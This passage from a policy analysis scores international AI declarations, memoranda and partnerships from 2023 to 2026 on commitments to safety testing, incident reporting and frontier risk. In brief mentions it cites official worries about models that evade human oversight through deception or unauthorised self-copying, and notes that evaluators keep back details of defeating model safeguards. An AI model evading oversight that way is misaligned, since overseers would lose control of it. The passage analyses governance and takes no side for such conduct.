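| Frame | Safety | Innovation |
| Safety testing | 2: "tools for safety testing" | 1: "tools, benchmarks and best practices" |
| Incident reporting | 0: no clause | 0: no clause |
| Frontier risk | 2: "identify, understand and as appropriate act" | 0: no clause |
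| Characteristic verb | "resolve", four times | "take note", six times |

The verbs in the New Delhi declaration make it harder to claim that growth displaced safety there. The text contains no firm promises about skills or computing power, as it would if the endorsers had traded duties on safety for duties on adoption. They only took note of a charter on wider access to AI resources, a repository of successful projects and a network of scientific institutions. According to Singh and colleagues, only 25 countries and organisations endorsed the charter. The declaration commits its endorsers to little on any subject, and to only slightly less on safety.

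### Seoul and Paris

The Seoul summit of May 2024 produced three texts, all in the Australian government's *The Seoul Declaration by countries attending the AI Seoul Summit* (2024). Leaders agreed to a declaration with an annex, the Seoul Statement of Intent, and ministers from a larger group of countries agreed to a separate statement the next day. The leaders called safety, innovation and inclusivity "interrelated goals", and the ministers built on the same three priorities, so all three texts frame AI in terms of both safety and innovation.

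The leaders' declaration scores two on testing because the leaders state in its annex a shared intent to make their technical methods compatible and to develop an international network for the science of AI safety. The annex also contains the summit texts' only reference to incidents, "the monitoring of AI harms and safety incidents". This scores only one because it is in a list of steps that governments "may" take, and monitoring harm does not necessarily mean telling another government about it. Frontier risk also scores one because the leaders recognised the "particular responsibility" of companies that develop frontier AI and noted those companies' pledges, but did not promise to do anything about the risks themselves.

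The ministers described the dangers much more precisely. They named models that could help non-state groups make chemical or biological weapons, and models that could evade human oversight through deception or by copying themselves without permission. These are close to the two risks that Schwab and colleagues single out, weapons uplift and loss of control. The ministers planned to work with companies, academics and civil society to identify thresholds beyond which a model's risks would be severe without safeguards, and hoped to have proposals ready before the Paris summit.

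The ministers' statement comes closer to a three than any other summit text. The UK government's *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks* presented it as countries agreeing for the first time to develop shared risk thresholds. The ministers' wording is weaker, because they only "plan to collaborate" and describe the proposals as an "ambition". They also did not say what would happen when a model crossed a threshold. A score of two is fairer, although a generous coder might give it a three.

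The ministers planned to share evaluation datasets through their AI safety institutes and to "collaborate in establishing safety testing guidelines". This is almost exactly the kind of promise given in the coding rule as an example of a two. They also recognised a growing role for governments in promoting outside evaluations of frontier models that could pose severe risks. The only incidents they mentioned were the accidents and disasters they hoped AI would protect people from.

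The ministers' statement is the strongest evidence in the series against the view that innovation framing simply displaces safety commitments. It has a full section on innovation, covering the use of AI in manufacturing and finance and help for small companies in obtaining resources, yet its clauses on frontier risk are more detailed than those in the Bletchley Declaration. The two subjects may not have competed because safety had its own section and the meeting was organized around three equal priorities. A text whose only stated purpose is growth could still displace safety commitments.

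The Paris statement of February 2025, the *Statement on Inclusive and Sustainable Artificial Intelligence for People and the Planet*, is harder to classify. In the final text published by the Prime Minister of Canada (2025), the participants aim to advance the public interest and "bridge digital divides". Neither aim is growth in the ordinary sense, but giving more people access to AI is closer to adoption than to reducing harm, so the text counts as innovation-framed, though with less confidence than New Delhi. If it were coded as having no frame, New Delhi would be the only innovation-framed summit text.

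The Paris statement says that the benefits of AI depend on "Trust and Safety". It praises the Bletchley and Seoul summits and adds that "we note the voluntary commitments launched there". Those include the companies' frontier pledges, so frontier risk scores one by reference. The participants also promised to keep working on risks to "information integrity", such as disinformation, but these fall outside frontier risk. The other two commitments score zero. Audits appear in a list of projects to support AI in the public interest, but without any indication that auditors would look for dangerous abilities. The statement does not mention the thresholds that ministers had hoped to propose by the Paris summit.

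Paris produced some firm actions on subjects other than safety. Founding members launched a platform and incubator for public-interest AI, and participants welcomed an observatory on AI's energy use with the International Energy Agency. Governments there could also have named an institution for testing models. The displacement view therefore fits Paris better than New Delhi, where the endorsers committed to little on any subject.

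Three days before the Paris summit, the Council of the European Union sent delegations a version of this text, *Statement on Inclusive and Sustainable Artificial Intelligence* (2025). A footnote in that version limits the statement to civil uses of AI and describes this as the approach of previous summits. A low score on this series therefore does not show what the same governments may have agreed on military AI.

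### Counting the words

Word counts are a useful check on the scores but too crude to determine a frame. The counts below include plurals, compounds such as "risk-based", names such as "AI Safety Summit" and headings within the texts. They exclude document titles and lists of signatories.

| Text | Testing | Incidents | Frontier risk | "risk" | "safety" | "voluntary" | "innovation" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
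| Bletchley Declaration | 2 | 0 | 2 | 18 | 12 | 0 | 2 |
| Seoul Declaration and annex | 2 | 1 | 1 | 5 | 22 | 0 | 5 |
| Seoul Ministerial Statement | 2 | 0 | 2 | 22 | 20 | 0 | 8 |
| Paris statement | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 4 | 1 | 3 |
| New Delhi declaration | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 10 | 4 |

The frequency of the word "innovation" distinguishes the texts poorly. The word appears four times in the New Delhi text, including once in a heading, and twice in the Bletchley text. The Seoul ministers' statement uses both "innovation" and "risk" the most, partly because it is the longest. The use of "risk" changed more, falling from 22 times in that statement to once in Paris and none in New Delhi.

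Singh and colleagues made their own count of references to AI safety and found 15 at Bletchley, 14 in Seoul, six in Paris and none in New Delhi. Their totals are higher because they seem to have included the word "safe". Adding it gives 15 for Bletchley and six for Paris, matching their figures, but the Seoul Declaration without its annex is still two short of their total. By either method, the sharp fall comes between Seoul and Paris.

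The use of "voluntary" is more surprising. The Bletchley Declaration was just as voluntary as the New Delhi one, but its signatories did not mention this. The New Delhi drafters used the word ten times and applied it to eight initiatives, including principles for retraining workers and a platform for sharing lessons about social programmes, which hardly anyone would mistake for regulation. The repetition suggests that some governments wanted reassurance that nothing in the text would bind them, whether it concerned safety or not. That would fit the interests view, although a count cannot show who asked for the word.

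### Who signed

Supporters of the continuity view claim that a growth agenda brings in more countries, so signatory numbers matter to their argument. Twenty-eight countries and the EU signed the Bletchley Declaration, and New Zealand joined them in October 2024. Ten countries and the EU agreed to the Seoul Declaration, though Singh and colleagues' table gives the number of countries as nine while naming ten. Twenty-seven countries and the EU agreed to the Seoul ministers' statement, including India, which had not joined the Seoul Declaration. The Paris statement was joined by 58 countries, counting the Vatican, along with the EU and the African Union Commission.

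Published totals for New Delhi disagree, partly because countries kept joining after the summit and partly because some writers counted organisations as countries. On 21 February, Business Today's *86 countries back India AI Impact Summit declaration* (2026) counted 86 countries, the EU and the UN's International Fund for Agricultural Development, for a total of 88 endorsers. The Embassy of India, Belgrade's *AI Impact Summit Declaration, New Delhi* (2026) lists 89 because it includes Bangladesh.

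Costa Rica and Guatemala had also joined by 24 February, bringing the total to 91, according to IANS's *91 countries and global organisations join New Delhi Declaration on AI Impact* (2026). The foreign ministry's list adds Colombia, and its 92 names are 90 countries, the EU and IFAD. Singh and colleagues' figure of 92 countries plus the EU and IFAD counts the two organisations twice.

More than three times as many countries endorsed the New Delhi declaration as the Bletchley Declaration. They included all of the 28 original Bletchley countries except Nigeria and Türkiye, and all ten countries behind the Seoul Declaration. Britain and the United States, which had refused to sign in Paris for different reasons, also endorsed it.

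This overlap partly provides the comparison needed to distinguish the three views, since the same governments accepted clauses on frontier risk in one text and left them out of another. The test is still weak because more than two years passed between the declarations, and the United States, for example, changed presidents in that time. Changes in what governments wanted could explain all of the difference. The overlap does rule out the explanation that safety clauses disappeared from the summit texts because the countries that cared about them stopped attending.

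### What companies pledged

Companies also made pledges at the summits. These are not international agreements, but host governments announced them, and they changed in much the same way as the declarations.

At Seoul, 16 organisations agreed to the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, each promising to publish a safety framework for severe risks before the Paris summit. The AGORA archive of AI policy documents reproduces the text in *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024). The 16 included Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, Anthropic, China's Zhipu.ai and the Technology Innovation Institute in Abu Dhabi. More had joined by February 2025, according to the UK government's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024).

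The framework had to explain how the company would decide that a model was too dangerous. Companies agreed to assess risks before deploying a model and, as appropriate, before and during training. They would set thresholds for intolerable risk, check how close their models were to crossing them, and describe what they would do if a model crossed one. If no safeguard could keep the risk below the threshold, they committed "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all". They also promised to follow existing good practice such as red-teaming, in which testers try to make a model behave dangerously.

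On the scale for governments, these pledges would score three on both testing and frontier risk, higher than any summit declaration. They would score only one on incidents, because the companies promised to encourage outsiders to report problems to them and to "work toward information sharing", but did not promise to notify anyone when something went wrong.

The pledges have weaknesses that the scores do not reflect. Each company sets its own thresholds, takes advice from its home government only "as appropriate", and may change its approach if it publishes its reasons. A company could therefore keep every promise while gradually raising the level of danger it considers tolerable. Even so, outsiders can compare a published threshold with what the company does.

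*The Big Picture* (2026), an analysis by the consultancy The Asia Group, gives the fullest account of the New Delhi Frontier AI Impact Commitments. Companies promised to publish, by the next summit, anonymised, aggregated information on how people use AI across the economy, and to improve their evaluations of AI in different languages, cultures and local settings. The consultancy expects companies to report progress through existing channels such as the reporting framework of the G7's Hiroshima Process.

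Fortune's *India's AI Impact Summit closes with the New Delhi Declaration* (2026) puts these under the heading "A pair of safety commitments". Under the coding rule, both would score zero on all three commitments. Data on use may help governments prepare for job losses, but it will not show whether a model can plan a cyberattack. India's technology ministry hopes the data will help governments in "mitigating risks associated with technological change", as quoted in Global Government Forum's *Declaration on leveraging AI ‘for growth and good’ endorsed at global summit*.

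The language pledge has a better claim to count as safety work, because testing only in English can miss mistakes that hurt people elsewhere. In *A Multilingual Paradigm for AI Created by All, for All*, Bhatia, Wisniak and colleagues (2026) give the example of health advice, where a test translated from English may overlook questions about tuberculosis, which is much more common in India than in the countries where most such tests originate. They call the pledge a massive step forward but warn that it could become a box-checking exercise, since many languages with millions of speakers appear in only one benchmark. They want independent evaluators, local experts and regular publication of results, none of which the voluntary pledge guarantees.

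The Asia Group names 11 companies behind the New Delhi pledges, and seven of them, including OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, had already signed at Seoul. Their earlier promises about thresholds still stand, so these companies have public commitments about dangerous models even though they made none at the 2026 summit. The governments' earlier commitments may also still stand, because a zero for New Delhi does not mean that a government withdrew what it agreed in Seoul.

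### Texts from outside the summit series

Texts that other international bodies produced in the same years help show whether the pattern is tied to innovation framing or only to these meetings.

In October 2023, the G7 published the *Hiroshima Process International Code of Conduct for Organizations Developing Advanced AI Systems*. Its stated purpose is to encourage "safe, secure, and trustworthy" AI around the world, which makes it safety-framed. According to TechRepublic's *G7 Countries Establish Voluntary AI Code of Conduct*, the code asks developers to evaluate risks before and after release, and to identify and mitigate "incidents and patterns of misuse" once a system is on the market. It also asks them to work towards reporting incidents to each other and to governments.

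The code covers incidents in much more detail than the Bletchley Declaration, which followed days later. But the governments promise nothing themselves and ask companies to follow voluntary guidance. The scale measures what states promise, so the code scores one on each commitment.

The code received less and less attention in later texts. In Seoul, leaders still supported its "operationalisation". In Paris, participants acknowledged the Hiroshima Process only in a list of initiatives, and the New Delhi declaration does not name it. It also appears to be missing from the texts that G7 leaders issued at their summit in Évian, France, in June 2026. The omission matters more for the G7 than for the AI summits because G7 members wrote the code.

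The change in emphasis had started a year earlier. In June 2025, at Kananaskis in Canada, G7 leaders issued a statement on AI for prosperity that focused on helping governments and smaller companies adopt the technology. *G7 France*, a background book for the following summit, describes the aims of the Canadian summit's digital work as growth, resilience and competitiveness, with some attention to inclusion and security. Digital subjects accounted for 47 percent of all commitments in the leaders' declarations that year, according to the G7 Research Group. The G7 was paying more attention to technology than ever, and its stated reasons for doing so were moving towards growth.

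The 2026 G7 summit in Évian only partly fits that account. The title of the G7's *Leaders' Statement for a More Balanced, Durable and Resilient Growth* (2026) emphasizes growth, but the leaders also pointed to the rapid advance of frontier models and gave their finance ministers and central bank governors a task in response. According to techpartner.news' *G7 leaders vow closer ties on AI* (2026), officials, regulators and cybersecurity experts would assess how such models could affect financial stability, productivity and jobs. The leaders also discussed a scheme to give "trusted partners" outside the United States access to advanced American models.

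Under the coding rule, the passage on frontier models scores two for frontier risk, the same as Bletchley, because it commits governments to study the effects of the most capable models and identifies who should do so. The score needs a caveat, because a banking crisis is only one kind of severe harm, and finance ministers are unlikely to spend much time on biological weapons or loss of control. Still, the case suggests that a statement with a title about growth can address frontier risk, as this economic statement did after a new capability frightened officials.

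The UN General Assembly adopted its first resolution on AI, number 78/265, by consensus in March 2024. Its title, "Seizing the opportunities of safe, secure and trustworthy artificial intelligence systems for sustainable development", combines development and safety, and most of its content concerns closing digital divides. It also encourages states to promote testing before deployment and to let users and outside researchers report misuse and incidents. Because it encourages these measures without promising them, it scores one on each. It has no clause on frontier risk. The leaders in Seoul credited the resolution with having "solidified the global understanding on the need for safeguards".

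The Council of Europe's Framework Convention is best described as rights-framed, because its parties must ensure that AI systems are consistent with human rights, democracy and the rule of law. It falls closer to safety than to innovation because the parties want to prevent a kind of harm. Where appropriate, they must require testing of AI systems before first use and after significant changes, and exchange information about serious effects of AI on rights, including effects that have already arisen in the private sector.

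Both clauses score two rather than three because each government can decide when testing or sharing is appropriate. The convention scores zero on frontier risk because it has no clause on the most capable models and parties need not apply it to activities that protect national security. The only binding AI treaty therefore covers catastrophic risk less fully than a non-binding statement by ministers in Seoul.

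Incident reporting is the commitment least closely tied to whether a text emphasizes safety or innovation. The most safety-focused summit declaration omits it, a mixed one mentions it briefly, and a development-focused UN resolution and a rights treaty both include it. Diplomats may find it awkward, since a duty to report an accident means telling a foreign government about a failure at home. Commitments on testing and frontier risk follow the framing more closely, although the Évian statement is an exception and the five summit texts do not allow a clear comparison.

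What governments want from international cooperation may explain some of this. In UN consultations in 2026, governments ranked capacity-building first, while most of the other groups put safety first. Many of the countries that came to New Delhi had more reason to ask for skills and computing power than for a threshold on dangerous models. Their priorities could have produced a text like the New Delhi declaration even under a title about safety. But a government that ranks safety second may still accept a clause on it if someone proposes one.

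## What memoranda and technology partnerships say

Summit declarations have so many signatories that it is hard to tell which of them wanted a clause left out. This is easier with memoranda between two governments. Britain and the United States have signed two that deal with AI, one about safety in April 2024 and one about technology and growth in September 2025, so the same two states can be compared under two framings. The comparison is imperfect because the governing party changed in both countries in the intervening seventeen months.

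### Britain and the United States under two frames

A British minister and Gina Raimondo, then US commerce secretary, signed the first memorandum on 1 April 2024. In a statement to UK Parliament (2024), the minister presented it as a way to follow through on commitments made at Bletchley. According to the UK government's summary, *Collaboration on the safety of AI* (2024), the two AI safety institutes intended to develop a shared approach to evaluating models and to "perform at least one joint testing exercise on a publicly accessible model". They also planned to research frontier models together, share information across all their activities and possibly exchange staff.

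The joint exercise scores three for safety testing because it has an identifiable actor, an object and a minimum number. It is a low three because the governments set no date and did not specify what the testers should look for. The model also had to be public already, so the exercise could not have stopped a dangerous release. Frontier risk scores two because the institutes would study frontier models together and the governments intended to build similar partnerships with other countries to "manage frontier AI risks". The summary has no clause on incidents, but the full text might, so that entry stays blank rather than zero.

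The promise was also shallow in Downs and colleagues' sense, because the memorandum mostly added detail to existing plans. Both governments had announced their institutes, and an intention to work together, in November 2023.

The AI section of the second text, the Technology Prosperity Deal, is reproduced in the White House's *Memorandum of Understanding Regarding the Technology Prosperity Deal*. It lists eight areas for collaboration between the two governments. The partnership between the institutes comes last, after subjects such as joint research, space, exports and workforce training. By then the American body had become the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) and the British one the AI Security Institute. Their shared mission is "to promote secure AI innovation". They are to work towards "best practices in metrology [the science of measurement] and standards development for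 AI models" and "improving understanding of the most advanced model capabilities", and to exchange staff.

This clause scores two for safety testing. In the introduction to the AI section, the governments say they will use their expertise in "metrology and evaluations to enable adoption and advance our collective security", which links measurement to security as well as adoption. A stricter coder could give the clause a one because it does not mention dangerous abilities. It scores one for frontier risk because it covers the most capable models but names no harm they might do. It scores zero for incident reporting. The closest commitment is a promise to share information on threats to universities and research organisations, which is about protecting research rather than AI systems going wrong.

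The main commitment dropped from the 2025 text is the 2024 requirement that the institutes test at least one model together. In 2025 they only had to work towards best practices. The plan for staff exchanges remained and became slightly firmer, because the institutes no longer merely "explore" it.

The deal's AI section does not use the word "safety", but its nuclear section does. There, the two governments support "the highest standards of safety, security and non-proliferation", alongside plans to review reactor designs within two years and license sites within one. The innovation framing therefore did not rule out safety language, even next to a promise of faster approvals. The difference may be due to regulators. The nuclear section names those that license reactors in each country, while neither country had a regulator for frontier AI models that could have insisted on a similar sentence.

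The 2025 deal does not affect existing agreements between the two governments, so the promises of 2024 presumably still stand. But the White House's *President Trump Signs Technology Prosperity Deal with United Kingdom*, a fact sheet issued at the signing, describes the deal as one that "strengthens and refocuses" the partnership between the institutes. The signed text uses neither verb and refers only to "advancing" the partnership. The fact sheet also lists the institutes first among its points on AI, although the clause about them comes last in the signed text.

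A commerce secretary signed the safety memorandum. The president and the prime minister signed the growth deal, and Michael Kratsios, director of the White House science office, promoted it in the fact sheet. These signatures do not fit the simplest version of the displacement view, in which safety drops out because economic officials take over. They do not show who drafted each text, but the safety clauses were not solely the concern of science officials.

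### Japan and Korea

Kratsios signed a similar memorandum with Japan in Tokyo on 28 October 2025, less than six weeks after the British deal. The *Memorandum of Cooperation Regarding the Technology Prosperity Deal* (2025), from Japan's Cabinet Office, opens with the same sentence as the British text about ushering in "the next Golden Age of Innovation" and has almost the same rule on 180 days' notice. The drafters evidently worked from the British text or a common template. This is evidence for one step in the displacement view, that each agreement becomes the starting point for the next. The summit declarations supported that step only weakly.

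Because so much of the wording is identical, the changes are informative.

| | Britain, September 2025 | Japan, October 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| What happens to the partnership | "advancing" | "advancing and refocusing" |
| Measurement | Metrology and standards development for AI models | Metrology for AI and industry standards development |
| Models to understand | "the most advanced model capabilities" | "both advanced AI models and sector-specific applications" |
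| Purpose of that understanding | None given | "to drive continued AI adoption" |
| Staff exchange | Yes | None |

The Japanese clause also covers measurement, standards and advanced models. It omits the staff exchange and the word "most", and it adds applications in particular sectors, which might include tools for reading X-rays or approving loans. Testing such tools can prevent harm, but it is a different job from finding out whether a general-purpose model could help someone make a weapon, and the institutes would have to divide their time between the two.

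The addition about adoption matters more for the score. In the British deal, evaluation serves both adoption and collective security. In the Japanese deal, the two governments want a "secure and trustworthy AI ecosystem", but they do not mention evaluations in the AI section, and they say they want to understand models so that more people will use them. Safety testing therefore scores one, because the deal mentions measurement but does not clearly link it to danger. Frontier risk and incident reporting score zero. A generous coder could give testing a two, since two named institutes intend to cooperate.

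In Tokyo, the governments did address harm by promising to safeguard "our children's digital wellbeing". They also promised to learn about each other's guidelines for AI development so that they could harmonise practices. This could bring in safety content later, because Japanese guidelines may contain some, but it depends on what officials choose to harmonise.

South Korea signed its own deal during the same presidential trip. According to the White House's *The United States Signs Technology Prosperity Deals with Japan and Korea*, the deal "refocuses" the partnership between CAISI and the Korean AI Safety Institute on "metrology and standards innovation". The summary uses the same words for Japan but omits a clause on understanding advanced models that is in the signed Japanese text, so the Korean deal may well contain one too. Korea gets a provisional entry for testing, and its other two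 entries stay blank.

Under Korea's deal, unlike the other two, the American government will work with its Korean counterparts to "reduce operational burdens" on technology companies and app platforms, particularly by removing barriers to new ways of hosting data. Demands like this usually belong in trade talks, so their presence in a technology partnership suggests that the United States was using the new format to pursue market access as well as research.

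### Pax Silica

The three bilateral deals at least mention the institutes, but the next American initiative, Pax Silica, did not. The US State Department leads this partnership to secure supply chains for chips, minerals, energy and AI. According to ITIF (2026), a Washington technology think tank, the seven original signatories to the Pax Silica declaration of December 2025 were the United States, Britain, Japan, South Korea, Singapore, Australia and Israel.

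The declaration, which NE Global's *U.S. launches “Pax Silica” initiative to unleash AI potential* reprints in full, begins with a shared commitment to "mutual prosperity, technological progress, and economic security". Its framing combines innovation and security, since the signatories want both growth and less dependence on countries that might coerce them. The declaration does not name China, but its references to "state-backed overcapacity" and "countries or entities of concern" leave little doubt that China is meant.

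The declaration scores zero on all three safety commitments. The signatories mention "frontier foundation models" once, between software platforms and network infrastructure in a list of products on which they want to form partnerships. Words about trust appear six times, and their meaning is clearest in the passage on information networks, where "trusted" means free from the control of countries of concern. A model could be trusted in that sense and still help a user design a pathogen. Testing could reveal that danger, but the declaration is about who owns the model.

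The State Department then based a set of bilateral texts on the declaration. The *Joint Statement of the United States and Israel* (2026) calls the two countries' January partnership on AI and critical technologies a cornerstone of Pax Silica. In June, Jacob Helberg, the under secretary in charge of the initiative, told reporters that the United States was working closely with the United Arab Emirates on an AI Acceleration Partnership, according to The National's *At the US Institute of Peace, the US announced new initiatives* (2026).

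India's accession to Pax Silica is the most interesting because of its timing. Bhandari (2026), writing for the Carnegie Endowment, notes that India was absent from the launch but signed two months later, on the last day of its own AI summit. PIO TV's *India-US Ai Opportunity Partnership After India Joins Pax Silica Initiative* reports that India also signed a bilateral addendum, the India–US AI Opportunity Partnership, on 20 February. The secretary of India's technology ministry signed for India. Within days, then, India promoted a voluntary platform for testing tools in the summit text and joined a supply-chain pact. This fits a division of labour between summit texts and technology partnerships, although the summit text was weak on safety.

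### The AI Opportunity statement

At the second Pax Silica summit in Washington on 25–26 June 2026, a larger group, the governments of 35 countries and regions, signed a text about regulation, the Joint Statement on AI Opportunity Partnership, according to Japan's Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Participation of Senior Deputy Minister AKAHORI in the second “Pax Silica Summit”* (2026). Company representatives joined some sessions. The ministry's short account mentions no testing institutes, as the displacement view would predict, though a press release may leave out many attendees.

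In the *Joint Statement on AI Opportunity Partnership*, published by Japan's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, the signatories support policies that "advance technological innovation and promote investment" and aim to champion "a pro-growth regulatory environment". They plan to cooperate on energy, minerals and chips, and will explore exporting their AI products together. They want private companies to drive the technology.

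A word count would mislead here, because the statement uses the verb "test" but doesn't commit any government to examining anything. The word appears in a passage about empowering people "to test, deploy, and scale secure and trusted AI ecosystems", and the testers are the builders, startups and platforms that want to bring a product to market. The statement scores zero on all three commitments.

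The governments behind Pax Silica's first declaration said nothing about how strictly states should regulate AI, but the signatories of the June statement took a position. MLex, a regulatory news service, summarises the statement in *US publishes list of nations signing Pax Silica AI declaration* (2026) as a commitment to "pro-growth policies over strict regulations". That is a little stronger than the text, in which the signatories only "support" and "aim to champion" such policies and do not mention strict regulation. A government could sign the statement and keep a demanding safety law by arguing that trust promotes investment.

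Japan and the United States had both joined the G7 statement at Évian only days before the Washington summit. That statement scored two for frontier risk despite the word "growth" in its title. The framing and the governments were nearly the same in both cases, but the occasions differed. At Évian the leaders were reacting to a new capability, while the Washington summit was about supply chains and investment. An agreement framed around growth can include a safety clause, but nobody adds one unless they have a particular danger in mind.

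In *The Purpose and Promise of Pax Silica*, Bean reports criticism that the initiative is non-binding, unfocused and inconsistent, for example in leaving out Canada and Mexico, but still considers it well placed. Ten partners, including Germany, Chile and the EU, joined at the June summit, bringing the total to 24, and ITIF counted 25 in August. The European Commission's *Commission signs Pax Silica declaration* (2026) presents the EU's signature as a commitment to "advance AI and supply chain security".

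Pax Silica also has funding, unlike most texts with higher safety scores. *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026) reports that on 1 July the State Department invited bids for up to three projects worth between $1 million and $50 million each. The main idea is a digital platform that records where chips and minerals come from and speeds them through customs, starting with a pilot in Panama. The US–UK and US–Japan technology deals do not require either side to spend anything.

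### The Shanghai organisation

China's alternative is a permanent institution. On 16 July 2026, 29 states signed an agreement in Shanghai to found the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO). Magliveras (2026), an international lawyer, sees it as part of a contest between China and the United States in which setting the world's norms for AI is a considerable prize.

An agreement that founds an intergovernmental organisation is ordinarily a treaty, so with WAICO's founding agreement, the Council of Europe's convention may no longer be the only binding text devoted to AI. Members of the convention owe duties about how AI is used, whereas WAICO's members are setting up a body, for which India's World lists a council, a secretariat and a mandate.

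The organisation's stated purpose includes both frames. According to China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Signing Ceremony of the Agreement* (2026), it should ensure the development of AI "in a beneficial, safe and fair direction for the benefit of all humanity". Unlike the American-led texts, the Chinese-led text includes the word "safe" in its purpose clause.

WAICO's functions are harder to connect with safety. The Regional Commonwealth in the Field of Communications (RCC), whose members are mostly former Soviet states and include six signatories, outlines the organisation in *World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization Established* (2026). The objectives include wider access to AI and the promotion of "safe, ethical, and trustworthy AI solutions". The main functions are harmonising technical standards, making systems work together and supporting open-source software. India's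 World adds capacity-building and coordination with the UN. Neither account mentions testing for dangerous abilities, incident reporting or frontier risk. Both are summaries, so all three entries stay blank, but WAICO's agreement probably mentions safety in its purpose clause and has little about it in the operative clauses.

China has testing projects outside WAICO. In Geneva that July, a Chinese government research academy launched an initiative that asks organisations worldwide to pool their capacity for evaluating models, according to Tanner and colleagues. An action plan released in Shanghai includes "security governance" among its eight areas. A coder who looked only at WAICO would therefore underrate Chinese work on testing, just as one who looked only at Pax Silica would underrate American work.

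The two groupings also overlap more than talk of rival blocs suggests. India's World notes that no Western or strongly Western-aligned country is among WAICO's founders and expects none to join. But Kazakhstan signed the Pax Silica declaration in June and the WAICO agreement in July, and Kenya, another founder, also belongs to the network of AI institutes that Britain coordinates. More states signed after Shanghai, on 31 July, including Brunei, Vietnam, Iran and Togo, according to Fudan University (2026). Governments with modest AI industries seem to join whatever offers them something, which fits the continuity view. It is too early to tell whether membership will lead them to build any capacity to test models.

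### Britain and Canada

The clearest recent text on safety testing came from Britain and Canada, acting without the United States. On 13 October 2026 they announced a renewed AI security partnership between their institutes, described in the UK Cabinet Office's *UK-Canada renewed AI security partnership* (2026). It follows a May 2024 partnership on the science of AI safety and, according to the governments, also builds on a 2025 growth and innovation partnership.

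The word "security" in the title covers more than espionage and hacking. The two governments want to "understand and respond to emerging risks", which makes the text both security-framed and safety-framed. They will hold regular exchanges on frontier capabilities, emerging risks and evaluation methods, explore staff exchanges and "coordinated evaluation activities", and work on common security standards. The text scores two on both safety testing and frontier risk.

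The new partnership is weaker on testing than the 2024 agreement between Britain and the United States. The institutes in that agreement intended to carry out a joint test, whereas these will explore whether to coordinate some tests. The new partnership goes further on information, which the governments plan to share more of, "including through appropriate Five Eyes channels for sensitive reporting". Five Eyes is the intelligence partnership of Britain, Canada, the United States, Australia and New Zealand. Its channels would suit reports of AI incidents, since a government may be more willing to admit a failure in secret than in public. The announcement does not say that incidents are covered, so the entry for incidents is blank.

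The scores for all eight texts are below. A dash marks an entry with only an official or press summary behind it.

| Text | Frame | Safety testing | Incident reporting | Frontier risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US–UK AI safety memorandum, April 2024 | Safety | 3 | – | 2 |
| US–UK Technology Prosperity Deal, September 2025 | Innovation | 2 | 0 | 1 |
| US–Japan Technology Prosperity Deal, October 2025 | Innovation | 1 | 0 | 0 |
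| US–Korea Technology Prosperity Deal, October 2025 | Innovation | 1 | – | – |
| Pax Silica declaration, December 2025 | Innovation and security | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| AI Opportunity statement, June 2026 | Innovation | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| WAICO founding agreement, July 2026 | Innovation and safety | – | – | – |
| UK–Canada AI security partnership, October 2026 | Security and safety | 2 | – | 2 |

Among the texts that the United States signed, the testing score never rises from one to the next. The decline could come from precedent, with each team of drafters trimming the previous text, or from a change in American policy in 2025. The table cannot separate these explanations, though Britain's entries help a little. Britain's score for frontier risk fell from two to one to zero in texts with the United States, then returned to two in the partnership with Canada, so Britain had evidently not lost interest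 in the subject. But the partner and the framing changed together, so either could explain the recovery.

No score for incident reporting is above zero. Even the governments that wanted to cooperate on testing did not publicly promise to tell each other about incidents.

### What the renamed institutes kept doing

The names of AI safety bodies changed along with the clauses. In December 2025 the International Network of AI Safety Institutes followed the British and American institutes in dropping "safety" from its name. The UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward* announced that it had become the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, with Britain as coordinator. Japan, South Korea, Singapore and Canada kept "safety" in the names of their own institutes.

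The network has ten members: Australia, Canada, the EU, France, Japan, Kenya, South Korea, Singapore, Britain and the United States. Six of them signed the Pax Silica declaration that same month. Israel, the seventh original signatory, is not a member of the network. This is close to the test needed to compare the three views, in which the same governments cooperate under two frames within weeks. All six accepted a growth and security text that did not include testing while they continued to cooperate on evaluation elsewhere. This supports the division-of-labour view more than the view that a growth agenda excludes testing altogether, at least for countries that already had an institute.

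The test is valid only if the evaluation work continued in substance. Before the renaming, the British institute, UK AISI, said it had begun to put joint testing with its American counterpart into practice. It had also published results for four large language models and run several pre-deployment tests. This went beyond the 2024 memorandum, which required only one joint exercise on a publicly available model.

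Afterwards the network moved towards common methods. In early 2026 it published a list of agreed practices and open questions for automated evaluation. NIST, the US standards agency that houses CAISI, announced the list in *International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation, and Science Publishes Consensus Areas*, so the United States was still taking part. In July the network issued its first full guidance, a best-practice document on automated evaluation of large language models (International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, 2026).

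The guidance addresses the problem that two teams can give the same model the same questions and get different scores, because one allowed it more time to reason or marked the answers more strictly. UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) summarises the advice in four parts. Evaluators should first decide what they want to find out and pick benchmarks that fit. They should then control the model's settings and the scoring criteria so that results are comparable. They should repeatedly try different prompts, tools and settings to draw out the model's best performance, a process called capability elicitation. Finally, they should keep proper logs and check for common errors.

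Elicitation is the part that matters most for safety. If testers clumsily ask a model for help with a cyberattack and it fails, they may conclude that it is harmless, when a more patient attacker would have succeeded. The guidance would help anyone looking for dangerous abilities, but it would equally help a bank choosing a model to summarise contracts. The network presents it as support for outside evaluators and for "trusted adoption of AI", and UK AISI speaks of assessing AI "for a wide spectrum of needs".

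Other publications show that members still work on severe dangers. The Canadian institute's companion post, ISED's *What information should AI evaluators share?*, argues that evaluators should report enough for others to understand and trust their results. According to UK AISI's summary, the Canadian institute exempts test data on cyberattacks and on chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear hazards, as well as details of how to defeat a model's safeguards. This exemption implies that some members run such tests. The network plans to work next on AI agents, which act on their own over many steps and are harder to evaluate than models that only answer questions.

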